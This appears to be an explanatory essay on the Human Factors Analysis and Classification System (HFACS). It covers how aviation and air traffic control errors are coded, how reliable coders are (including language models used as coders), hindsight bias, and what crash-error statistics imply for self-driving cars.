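| The pilots became absorbed in the light | Precondition: adverse mental state | The captain and first officer discussed the fitting for more than two minutes |
| Nobody had the sole task of flying | Precondition: crew resource mismanagement | The first officer was responsible for flying while he tried to fix the light |
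| The pilots could not see that they were descending | Precondition: physical environment | There was no moon, and the land below had few lights |
| The altitude warning was easy to miss | Precondition: technological environment | On Eastern's aircraft, the flashing alert light did not work below 2,500 feet, which left only the tone |
| The crew could not confirm that the wheel was down | Precondition: technological environment | The sight needed a light in the wheel well, but the switch was on the captain's panel |
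| The pilots had little practice with one autopilot mode | Organisational influence: operational process; provisional | Company policy limited its use, and NTSB thought this might have affected the crew's understanding |

Shappell and Wiegmann use this crash as an example of both a skill-based error and crew resource mismanagement. The codes are compatible because the first describes what the pilots failed to do and the second describes how they had divided the work. Fixation is harder to place because Shappell and Wiegmann mention it both in connection with skill-based errors and as an adverse mental state. The table lists the missed instruments as the act and the pilots' absorption in the light as the condition behind it.

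The altitude hold shows why some codes should be provisional. Shappell and Wiegmann state that someone disconnected it inadvertently. According to the FAA, however, investigators never determined why the aircraft left 2,000 feet. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the control wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two autopilot systems was in use, would release the hold without moving the autopilot lever.

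The accident does not fit three codes that an analyst might consider. Eastern's training required one pilot to monitor the flight at all times, but there is no sign that the crew knowingly ignored this, so their failure to monitor was not a violation. It was not a perceptual error either, because the pilots were not responding to an illusion. They had working altimeters and did not look at them in time. A medical examiner found a large tumour in the captain's brain and suggested it might have narrowed his field of vision, but the NTSB concluded that it had not contributed to the crash, so an analyst should not code it as an adverse physiological state.

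The controller is hard to classify under the scheme. An analyst could code his vague question as poor communication between the crew and the ground, or treat him as a second operator with his own unsafe acts and preconditions. He thought the reading of 900 feet was false because the equipment often briefly showed wrong altitudes, and no rule required him to warn the crew. The lack of a rule would be an organisational influence on air traffic control rather than on the airline.

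The table has no entry for unsafe supervision because NTSB judged Eastern's training adequate and neither account describes what the crew's direct supervisors did. FAA says that airline captains at the time had absolute control and that junior crew members tended to wait for orders. This might suggest a code for organisational climate, but it describes the whole industry, and neither account shows that it affected this crew's actions.

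The NTSB's recommendations mostly concerned the conditions in the table. The board wanted the flashing alert to work at every altitude, a switch beside the sight for the wheel-well light, and procedures for controllers who notice an aircraft far from its assigned height. Airlines later adopted training in crew resource management, partly because of this crash. An investigator who cited only the pilots' inattention would have had little to recommend beyond telling pilots to be more attentive.

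### What the FAA found in 1,020 commercial accidents

Shappell and colleagues coded US commercial accidents from 1990 to 2002. They used only accidents in which the NTSB had identified an error by the crew or their supervisors, about two-thirds of the total. Of these 1,020 accidents, 181 involved air carriers and 839 commuter airlines and air taxis. Six flight instructors did the coding after about 16 hours of training. At least two of them coded each accident independently and then settled any differences. The coders agreed on more than 85 per cent of the causes, though this figure does not account for agreement by chance. Human factors specialists then reviewed the codes and changed fewer than 5 per cent of them.

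For each category, the table gives the number and share of accidents with at least one cause in that category. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because most accidents had several causes.

| Category | All accidents | Air carriers | Commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based errors | 576 (56.5%) | 42.5% | 59.5% |
| Decision errors | 374 (36.7%) | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Perceptual errors | 66 (6.5%) | 5.5% | 6.7% |
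| Violations | 236 (23.1%) | 17.1% | 24.4% |
| Physical environment | 592 (58.0%) | 37.0% | 62.6% |
| Technological environment | 15 (1.5%) | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| Adverse mental states | 66 (6.5%) | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| Adverse physiological states | 24 (2.4%) | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Physical or mental limitations | 45 (4.4%) | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Crew resource mismanagement | 109 (10.7%) | 18.8% | 8.9% |
| Personal readiness | 3 (0.3%) | 0% | 0.4% |
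| Inadequate supervision | 36 (3.5%) | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 8 (0.8%) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Failure to correct a known problem | 0 (0%) | 0% | 0% |
| Supervisory violations | 2 (0.2%) | 0% | 0.2% |
| Resource management | 4 (0.4%) | 2.2% | 0% |
| Organisational climate | 4 (0.4%) | 0% | 0.5% |
| Operational process | 50 (4.9%) | 11.6% | 3.5% |

Skill-based errors were the most common unsafe acts, but few of them resembled the crew's lapse of attention in the Everglades. Errors in handling the aircraft were especially common, such as failing to allow for the wind or maintain enough speed. If designers treat the 56.5 per cent as slips and lapses, and add reminders and clearer controls, they will miss much of the problem.

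Violations were less common but more closely linked to deaths. In commuter accidents, the odds that a violation was among the causes were about three times as high when someone died, and five times as high in darkness or cloud as in clear daylight. The usual violation in poor visibility was deliberately flying into cloud under rules meant for pilots who can see where they are going. If the pilot did this by accident, the coders classed it as a decision error. They coded "flight into known adverse weather" as a decision error in 11 cases and as a violation in 10. The coding therefore depended on what the investigators had concluded about the pilot's intentions.

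Supervisory and organisational causes rarely appear in the results. None of the 1,020 accidents had a supervisor's failure to correct a known problem among its recorded causes, which is hard to believe. Shappell and colleagues suspected that investigators were not reporting such causes. They cite a study of 48 accidents in Indian civil aviation, which found organisational influences in 52 per cent and unsafe supervision in 25 per cent. Indian airlines may differ from American ones, but the gap is so large that what the investigators looked for probably explains part of it.

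The mix of unsafe acts barely changed over the 13 years. Shappell and colleagues concluded that safety programmes had either affected all types of error equally or produced no lasting effect. The shares can't distinguish between these explanations, because they would also stay the same if every type of error became rarer at the same rate.

### What the FAA found in 5,011 air traffic control reports

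Scarborough, Bailey and Pounds (2005), in *Examining ATC Operational Errors Using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, applied HFACS to 5,011 reports of incidents from 1998 to 2002. In most of these incidents, controllers had let aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Investigators had ticked a total of 10,754 causes on a standard form. The researchers dropped 1,350 marked only "other". They classed 8,093 of the remaining 9,404 (86 per cent) as skill-based errors and 1,311 (14 per cent) as decision errors, and put none in any other category.

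To get these figures, two air traffic control experts assigned each of 48 items on the form to an HFACS category, and the researchers then added up the ticks from the 5,011 reports instead of reading each one. Scarborough and colleagues acknowledge that the form had no place to record preconditions, supervision or organisational influences. The zeros for those levels therefore do not show that such factors were absent from the incidents. The experts also assigned no item to perceptual errors or violations. For example, they classed failing to use a handover checklist as a decision error, although a controller might equally have forgotten it or knowingly skipped it.

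The 86 per cent figure depends heavily on two items. The experts classed failures to understand the information on the radar display (1,205 cases) and failures to project what would happen next (2,396 cases) as skill-based. Both could involve conscious reasoning, as when a controller works out whether two flight paths will cross. If the experts had classed both as decision errors, that category would have made up 52 per cent of the total and skill-based errors 48 per cent.

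Scarborough and colleagues concluded from the figures that training in attention and scanning deserved more emphasis, because software to support controllers' decisions would prevent only decision errors. If the two items were counted in the other category, the same 9,404 ticks would support decision aids about as well.

### Why versions of HFACS differ

The 2000 version of HFACS has 17 categories. Adding two more, for the physical and technological environments, made 19, the number in the full version that Shappell and colleagues describe. Their results cover 18 because they merged the two types of violation. Scarborough and colleagues also merged the violations but left out the environmental categories, so their table has 16. Some of these differences come from a change in the theory and others from how much detail the available records contained.

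The US military version is more detailed. Version 8.0, dated May 2022, divides the four levels into 18 groups with about 100 specific codes, such as "Fatigue" and "Misinterpreted/Misread Instrument". The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Coast Guard agreed to use it in place of version 7.0, for accidents on land and at sea as well as in the air. It made several changes:

- **Violations became "known deviations".** They now include work-arounds that leaders accept and consider necessary. The definition still requires the person to have departed from a rule deliberately, although the instructions confusingly list lack of knowledge as one possible reason for a work-around.
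- **The group for misperception disappeared.** Misreading an instrument is now a performance error, and misjudging distance or speed is a judgement error. Spatial disorientation, which also covers sensory illusions, became a physiological precondition. This keeps the distinction between an illusion and the response to it, but there is no longer a separate category of perceptual error.
- **Similar codes merged.** Two codes for poor decisions had caused so much confusion and debate among investigators that the working group combined them, partly to help coders agree.
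- **Training gained its own groups.** One covers operators who lack training or recent practice, and another covers inadequate training programmes. A new group for the safety culture of a unit joined the supervisory level.

Version 8.0 also still links routine violations to supervision. It has one code for an operator who follows an unofficial practice that has become normal, and another for a supervisor who let it become normal.

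The instructions state that every unsafe act will have at least one precondition in the individual. This stops investigators from simply blaming the operator, but it also guarantees that they will find preconditions. The FAA's coders, who had no such rule, recorded adverse mental states in only 6.5 per cent of accidents. A higher figure in a military database, where the rule applies, would therefore not show that military crews are more tired or distracted.

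Similar codes can also belong to different categories in different versions. In 2000, Shappell and Wiegmann listed a failure to prioritise attention as a skill-based error. In version 8.0, ineffective prioritisation of tasks is a judgement error, while a breakdown in checking the instruments is a performance error. The Everglades crew made both errors, so an analyst who recorded only a skill-based error under the old version might add a judgement error under the new one.

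## Checking whether the coding can be trusted

Two analysts who code the same accident with the same version of HFACS may choose different categories. The usual test is to have them work separately and count how often they agree. But a simple percentage overstates how reliable their coding is when a category is rare, because in most cases they will agree that it does not apply.

### Correcting for chance

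Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 causal factors is a perceptual error. Each coder chooses 5 factors, and 2 of those factors are the same.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| First coder: no | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 94 per cent of the factors, but almost all of that comes from the 92 that neither chose. Kappa corrects for this by using the agreement expected if each had picked 5 factors at random. The probability that both would pick a given factor is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the probability that neither would is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.905.

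Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance.

### Coding causes that someone else has extracted

Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day course to classify 95 causal factors, five for each of the 19 HFACS categories. Each factor was a single sentence based on a real accident. Kappa was 0.79 for choosing the level and 0.67 for choosing the category. Raw agreement on the category was 69 per cent. This is only slightly higher than kappa because two people choosing at random among 19 equally common categories would agree only about 5 per cent of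 the time.

Whether 0.67 is good enough depends on the scale. Ergai cites one that rates it "substantial" and another on which it only just supports tentative conclusions. The average also hides large differences between categories, as the figures for unsafe acts and supervision show.

| Category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Skill-based errors | 0.56 |
| Decision errors | 0.46 |
| Perceptual errors | 0.72 |
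| Routine violations | 0.76 |
| Exceptional violations | 0.63 |
| Inadequate supervision | 0.51 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 0.49 |
| Failure to correct a known problem | 0.82 |
| Supervisory violations | 0.53 |

Decision errors had the lowest kappa of all 19 categories, and skill-based errors were also among the lowest five. For one sentence, 66 per cent of the coders chose decision error and 31 per cent chose skill-based error. This is awkward for designers because the choice of remedy often depends on whether an error is a slip or a mistake, which is roughly the distinction between these two categories.

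Some disagreements arose because the sentences being coded contained too little information. In one, a forklift driver underestimated the weight of a container and the forklift tipped over. Most coders (73 per cent) called this a perceptual error, but 20 per cent called it a decision error. Ergai points out that the driver might have misjudged the load by eye or made a bad plan. Other disagreements arose because some coders coded the consequences of an act instead of the act. When a construction worker smoked marijuana on the job, half the coders chose exceptional violation, but 31 per cent coded the mental or physical state that the drug would have caused.

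Two weeks later, 59 of the coders classified the sentences again. They chose the same category as before 78 per cent of the time, so some of the disagreement between people probably reflects each person's own inconsistency.

The conditions were favourable because Ergai had tested the sentences on students and rewritten the confusing ones, and nobody had to find the causes in a report. The developers of HFACS were also involved, as Scott Shappell was one of Ergai's advisers and he and Douglas Wiegmann co-wrote the journal version, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). The journal version's abstract concludes that the results support the reliability of HFACS, but the dissertation's abstract reports that five categories fell below the minimum standard.

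### Coding whole accidents

An investigator has to decide what the causes were before classifying them. Several tests that included both steps used an earlier US military version of HFACS, which had 147 detailed codes. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, asked 123 naval aviators on a safety officers' course to code one of two real accidents from a summary. Across the two accidents, at least half of the aviators selected the same code in 17 cases. None of the 17 met O'Connor's strict standard for agreement, which required about 89 per cent of the aviators to give the same answer. For example, 78 per cent selected a failure to scan the instruments properly.

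O'Connor also compared the aviators with two human factors specialists, who had agreed on 47 codes for the two accidents. The aviators matched the specialists significantly more often than chance on 15 of these codes and significantly less often on 17. For example, the specialists thought one crew had misread an instrument, but only 16 per cent of the aviators selected that code. The specialists could have been wrong, but someone using the aviators' codes to decide what to fix would have had a different list of problems.

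In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010) had 22 military officers code an incident from an interview with someone involved in it. The mean kappa was high, at 0.75, but at least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5 per cent of the codes selected as causes. They agreed much more about which codes did not apply.

Kappa is meant to correct for this kind of easy agreement, but some versions do so better than others. According to Ergai, the researchers used a "free" kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options. For a yes-or-no choice, that is always 0.5, however rare the category. In the worked example above, this version would give (0.94 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.88 instead of 0.37. If a report doesn't specify which version of kappa was used, readers cannot tell how much the rejected codes have raised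 the value.

Real investigators usually work in teams, but one study found no sign that teamwork solves the problem. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 student safety officers into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two accidents. At least half of the groups agreed on 91.0 per cent of the unselected codes but only 14.6 per cent of the selected ones. The lower figure does not show that teams do worse than individuals, because the accidents differed from the 2010 incident.

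Coders can disagree about categories as well as detailed codes. In Olsen's study of military air traffic control, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), four controllers and three human factors specialists trained themselves with a workbook and then classified the findings from 14 incident reports. Ergai reports that the controllers agreed on the category 36 per cent of the time and the specialists 35 per cent, so expertise in human factors made no visible difference. Agreement on the level was higher, at 65 per cent for the controllers and 56 per cent for the specialists.

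*HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* (Li and Harris, 2005) reports more encouraging results from 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. The two coders were an instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist. Across 18 categories, kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 and raw agreement from 72 to 96 per cent. An analyst could place some trust in a trend in the most consistently coded categories but should be wary of one in the least consistent.

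### Why the results diverge

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Two of the three reviewers had developed HFACS. Bruce Burnham (2017) of the US Air Force Safety Center argued in a letter to the journal that the review had listed O'Connor's three studies as reliable based on their overall figures, although O'Connor and his co-authors had found the agreement on causes unacceptable. By his count, only six of the 14 papers had specifically examined agreement between coders, and five of those had found HFACS unreliable.

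Shappell replied that the detailed codes were additions by particular organisations and not part of HFACS. He attributed poor results to untrained coders, altered categories, small numbers of accidents, and studies that made people identify causes before classifying them.

His point about the detailed codes is fair, since more options leave more room for disagreement. But it does not explain Olsen's results, because those coders used the ordinary HFACS categories on findings the researcher had already identified. Training may explain part of the gap, as Ergai suggests, since a workbook is a poor substitute for a two-day course. However, only seven people took part, and nobody has shown how much a course would narrow the gap. The complaint about making people identify causes is weaker, because investigators have to do this in practice, and a test that leaves it out measures the reliability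 of the categories rather than of an investigation.

According to Burnham, the US Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because it considered the military version of the framework unreliable. The US Department of Defense's instructions for version 7.0 make the detailed codes optional for less serious accidents. Shappell thought it unwise to abandon the framework when the military could have cut the number of codes instead.

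An organisation that wants to rely on its own HFACS figures should therefore test its own coders:

1. Have at least two people code the same sample of full reports without consulting each other.
2. Compare the causes they identified before comparing the categories they chose.
3. Calculate kappa for each category, and state which version of kappa it is.
4. Discuss the disagreements, rewrite the unclear definitions, and test them on new reports.

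The FAA's coders settled their differences by discussion, which gives every cause a single code but does not show that another pair would have chosen the same one. If two categories remain hard to tell apart, analysts can combine them, or show how the result would change if the doubtful cases were moved from one to the other. Scarborough and colleagues classed 86 per cent of air traffic control causes as skill-based, a result that would not have held under that check.

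### Language models as coders

Reading thousands of reports is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the coding. *Automating HFACS-Based Mishap Analysis Using AI-Assisted Text Classification* (Plioutsias and Sarkar, 2026) describes a tool that searches accident reports for wording associated with each HFACS category. The paper offers the tool as a first sort for investigators to review, because matching phrases misses much of the context.

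In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 accident narratives from general aviation, which includes private flying. There were 100 narratives for each of ten groups of codes in version 8.0, and GPT-5 wrote synthetic ones where there were too few real examples. On a test set of real accidents, the trained model named every group that applied, and no others, 18 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent before training. Its score for partial matches was 88 per cent.

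The gap between these scores matters because most of the value of HFACS comes from the combination of codes. A model that correctly identifies a skill-based error but misses the pilot's fatigue omits the factor that might lead to a remedy. The trained model outperformed GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash on the main measures, but those were small models from 2025, so the comparison is little evidence of how it would compare with the best models of late 2026.

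*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026), a larger study, tested six models on the police narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models had to code six facts about each crash, and could answer "Unknown". They agreed with the official database most often on the manner of the collision and on whether someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. They agreed least often on the lighting, the road surface and whether there were roadworks. Agreement varied more between facts than between models.

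GPT-5.5 High agreed with the database more often than the other five models, but a rule that always gave the most common official answer agreed even more often. That rule would have a kappa of zero because it gives the same answer for every crash. A set of keyword rules achieved about the same kappa as the best model. The questions concerned matters of fact, whereas HFACS requires a judgement about what someone intended or perceived.

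Bharati and colleagues report agreement rather than accuracy because they could not verify the official codes. When a model and the database differ, either may be wrong, the researchers may have paired the narrative with the wrong record, or the narrative may have left out the relevant fact. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the narrative and the official codes come from the same police report. If the officer misunderstood the crash, the same mistake can appear in both the model's output and the database.

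HFACS labels are even less certain. A model trained to match them will also learn the habits of the people who assigned them, including which causes they tend to overlook. Ahmadi and colleagues left out supervision and organisation because general aviation accidents rarely involve organisational factors. Their model therefore can't identify these causes even when the narrative describes them. To establish that a label names the true cause, researchers would need evidence from outside the report, such as interviews with the people involved or a test of whether changing the suspected condition makes the error rarer.

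### Labels given in hindsight

Some critics argue that even perfect agreement between coders would not make "error" a sound explanation. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes attributing error as a social and psychological judgement, not an objective, technical one. People usually make this judgement after they know how events turned out, and that knowledge distorts it.

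Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes experiments on hindsight bias and outcome bias. In studies of hindsight bias, researchers tell some participants how a historical event ended, then ask everyone to estimate how likely various endings were. Those who know the ending rate it as more likely than the others do, even after being warned about the bias and told to ignore what they know. In studies of outcome bias, people judge the quality of a decision by its result. Anaesthetists who reviewed identical descriptions of care rated it as substandard when the patient came to harm and acceptable otherwise.

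A coder is in the same position as these reviewers. Anyone who reads the transcript of the Everglades crash knows that the half-second tone mattered, so the 87 seconds before the first officer questioned the altitude seem inexplicably long. To the crew, the tone was one short sound while they were working on a different problem. Woods and Cook therefore recommend asking why an action made sense to people at the time, given what they knew, what they were attending to and which goals they were trying to balance. They call this local rationality.

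They also argue that the search for causes tends to stop at the nearest person who could have acted differently. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found that observers in general differed widely. They differed because the method required them to combine what they heard from a clock with what they saw through a telescope, so dismissing Kinnebrook had not made the method more precise.

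Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, give a similar history of the lookalike flap and landing-gear controls. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis traced landing accidents in the B-17 bomber to these controls. He fitted a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. "Pilot error" was a true description of the accidents, but an investigation that stopped there would have left the levers unchanged.

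Read and colleagues go further and argue that accidents in complex systems come from interactions between people, equipment and organisations, so an analyst should study how the whole system produced the outcome instead of looking for the part that failed. On this view, a list of separate causes is inadequate however many levels it has. A list for the Everglades crash can include both the burnt-out bulbs and the quiet altitude warning, but it does not show how the bulbs drew the crew's attention away from the warning.

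### Whether coders look beyond the operator

Defenders of HFACS can reply that its upper levels exist to prevent investigators from stopping at the operator. An analyst who coded the B-17 accidents properly would record the levers as part of the technological environment. Ergai reports that the safety researcher Sidney Dekker objected that HFACS only moves the error further up the organisation, without explaining why the operator erred. Hindsight affects judgements about managers too. In the parable that opens *Behind Human Error*, reformers blame managers and designers for an operator's mistake. The managers protest that they had deadlines and budgets and could not have known the consequences, and the reformers have no good answer.

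Still, the upper levels would be useful if they led investigators to conditions that someone could change, but coders rarely find causes there. In the FAA's 1,020 commercial accidents, each supervisory and organisational category appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2010) covered 2,025 civil accidents with 3,525 contributing factors, or fewer than two per accident, which leaves little room for causes at four levels. The bureau also describes an earlier study of 169 Australian accidents, in which researchers could analyse only unsafe acts and their preconditions because so few cases had causes at higher levels.

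Results vary between countries, so these low figures do not show that the categories are useless. The Indian study found far more organisational causes than the FAA's did, and Li and Harris found that Taiwan differed from the United States at the two upper levels. Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* that some factors could fit at the individual, supervisory or organisational level, which may make coding less consistent. Three of the four supervision categories in Ergai's test had a kappa below 0.55, so coders may disagree about these causes even when investigators report them.

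ATSB did find statistical links between the levels. Accidents with inadequate supervision were more likely to involve adverse mental states, poor crew coordination and skill-based errors. This may be because weak supervision makes errors more likely, or because investigators who look closely at supervision record more causes of every kind. ATSB cautions that accident data cannot establish causation. The data leave out the many occasions when poor supervision did no harm.

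The bureau also had to add a group of outside influences, because the original scheme had no clear place for causes beyond the operator's organisation. The group covers air traffic control, maintenance, airports, regulators and other people. The controller in the Everglades case would fit in this group.

The critics are therefore largely right about how people use HFACS, though the fault lies as much in the investigations as in the categories. An analyst can reduce the problem by treating an empty upper level as a reason to ask more questions, and by recording whether investigators looked for causes there or just did not report any. The critics do not reject all classification. Woods and Cook say that researchers can often predict what kinds of errors people will make, but are poor at predicting when errors will happen or how many. Chapanis, for example, needed to know only that some pilots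 would keep confusing the two levers, not which pilots would do it.

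## Choosing which human errors an AI system should prevent

Designers can use counts of past errors to decide what an AI system should do. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Count the errors by type.** Use records of real events, and note which types occurred together.
2. **Ask which types the machine would not make.** A computer does not get drunk or sleepy, but it will drive too fast if its software allows it.
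3. **Estimate the harm avoided.** The most common type of error may not be the most harmful.
4. **Add the errors the machine brings.** Subtract the harm they do from the harm avoided.

Written as a formula:

Net benefit = Σ (*nᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *hᵢ*) − harm from the machine's own errors

Here *nᵢ* is the number of events involving a type or combination of errors, *pᵢ* is the share of those events that the machine would prevent, and *hᵢ* is their average harm. Past records can supply *n* and *h*. Before the system is in use, *p* and the last term are largely guesses, and most disputes are about them.

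### Counting crashes by driver error

Between 2005 and 2007, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent investigators to the scenes of thousands of crashes. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby used this survey to estimate what self-driving cars could prevent. All three worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by motor insurers. They sorted drivers' errors in 5,471 of the crashes into five types. The examples come from IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020).

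| Type of error | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other type | Distraction, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Overcorrecting, a poor evasive manoeuvre | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's next move | 17% |

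The shares add up to 114 per cent because the last three rows overlap. A crash in which the driver speeds, misjudges a gap and then oversteers is counted in all three. The first row covers crashes in which sensing was the only type of error, so a crash involving a distracted driver who was also speeding appears under planning instead. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* gives the figures from the study's first release, which were 24 per cent for sensing and 39 per cent for planning, with a total of 113 per cent.

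IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) assigns each crash to only one category. Sensing alone accounts for 23 per cent, incapacitation for 10, poor driving decisions of all kinds for 61, unknown reasons for 4 and vehicle failure for 2. The last three rows of the table total 81 per cent rather than 61 because they count some crashes more than once, which adds about 20 points.

The survey also has gaps. Mueller (2022) reports in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* that the survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight for which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. Leaving out the early hours probably makes drunk and sleepy driving look rarer than it is.

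### What "94 per cent of crashes" means

In the survey reported in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), investigators assigned the "critical reason" for the crash to the driver in 94 per cent of cases, to the vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in 2 per cent, and could not identify it in the rest. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash. It is often the last failure in a chain, which corresponds to a hole in the last slice of Reason's Swiss cheese model. People often cite the 94 per cent figure as the share of crashes caused by human error, but NHTSA warns readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault.

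One of Mueller's cases shows that a single critical reason can leave out other causes. A driver was going downhill round a bend in the rain, near the speed limit, when her car slid on standing water and hit a utility pole. The rear tyres had no tread left. Investigators gave the tyres as the critical reason, so the crash falls outside the 94 per cent. But they also recorded the wet road and a speed too high for the conditions, and slower driving might have prevented the crash. Likewise, many crashes inside the 94 per cent will have had contributing factors in the road or the vehicle.

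The 2 per cent figure for vehicles is especially weak evidence because investigators looked only at the outside of the cars. Yet a witness told Maine's legislature that drivers cause 94 per cent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 per cent, while arguing that no data supported vehicle safety inspections.

The 94 per cent is also a poor guide to what automation could prevent, since a machine's failure can also be the last in the chain. Even the share of crashes attributed to sensing errors depends on how analysts count. Counted by critical reason, failures to recognise a hazard, together with sleep and similar failures to act, account for about 45 per cent of all crashes. Mueller and her co-authors reached 33 per cent for roughly the same errors because they left out crashes that also involved a planning, predicting or execution error.

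### A third of crashes, or nearly three-quarters

For their estimate, Mueller and colleagues imagined that every vehicle drove itself. They assumed that these vehicles would prevent all the crashes due to sensing alone or incapacitation, and none of the others. In the formula, *p* is therefore 1 for the first two rows of the table and 0 for the rest, which gives 23 + 10 = 33 per cent.

IIHS acknowledges that this would require perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. If the vehicles failed to prevent one in ten of these crashes, the total would fall to about 30 per cent. Setting *p* to 0 for the remaining crashes makes the estimate too low, because some distracted drivers who were speeding would have stopped in time if they had been watching the road. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

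IIHS uses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 to illustrate the difficulty. The car's software first failed to identify her correctly at the side of the road, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, and finally failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre. Better sensing would have solved only the first problem.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE, 2020), a coalition of self-driving car companies and advocacy groups, objected that companies can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. The study had linked these behaviours to 38 per cent of crashes. Adding them to the 34 per cent in the first release gives 72 per cent.

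PAVE was right that a machine need not copy human violations. Drivers often choose to speed, so better perception would not prevent it, but software lacks their motives for speeding. However, the sum is too simple. Mueller's figures for the different kinds of planning error add up to 44 per cent, but only 41 per cent of crashes involved any of them, so some crashes involved more than one kind. The 38 per cent may therefore count a crash twice if the driver was both speeding and making an illegal manoeuvre. Many of these drivers may also have made other errors that would have caused a crash anyway.

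The two sides' positions were closer than their estimates. IIHS said that cars might prevent only a third of crashes if they drove too much like people, and that designers would have to put safety ahead of passengers' preferences. PAVE replied that its members already intended to do so. Neither estimate completes the third step of the procedure, because both count crashes without weighting them by harm. PAVE also described the study's result as a share of road deaths, which the study had not measured.

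### What the crash records show

Six years later, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied real driverless cars in *Rise of the machines*. They compared human drivers with cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company, using data from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 comparable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower.

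Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the government, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To find comparable crashes, Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. These judgements were subjective but had some support, as the reports mentioned police involvement in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the "no" cases.

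| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers' | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Side or angled collision | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Another vehicle ran into the back | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

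The largest reduction is in crashes that depend mostly on the car's own driving. The car has less control over whether someone hits it from behind. The result for cyclists is based on three crashes and is probably due to chance. Waymo, which has an interest in the outcome, counted 7 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 46 expected from its human benchmark.

These are types of crash, not types of error. A driver may hit the car ahead because they were distracted, followed too closely or braked badly, and the figures don't show which of these became less common.

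The crash records also do not establish that the forecast of 33 per cent was too low by half. The forecast concerned serious crashes on all kinds of road across the United States, with every vehicle driving itself. The records cover one company in four urban areas, exclude freeways, include minor crashes, and come from streets where most of the other drivers were human. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than human drivers', partly because about half of its cars in the comparable crashes had nobody inside.

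Still, a car that avoided only the errors in the first two rows of IIHS's table would be unlikely to have a rate 68 per cent lower. Waymo's cars probably avoid many human planning errors as well, as PAVE said they could. The records do not show whether other companies' cars do the same, because those companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

### The errors that driverless cars brought

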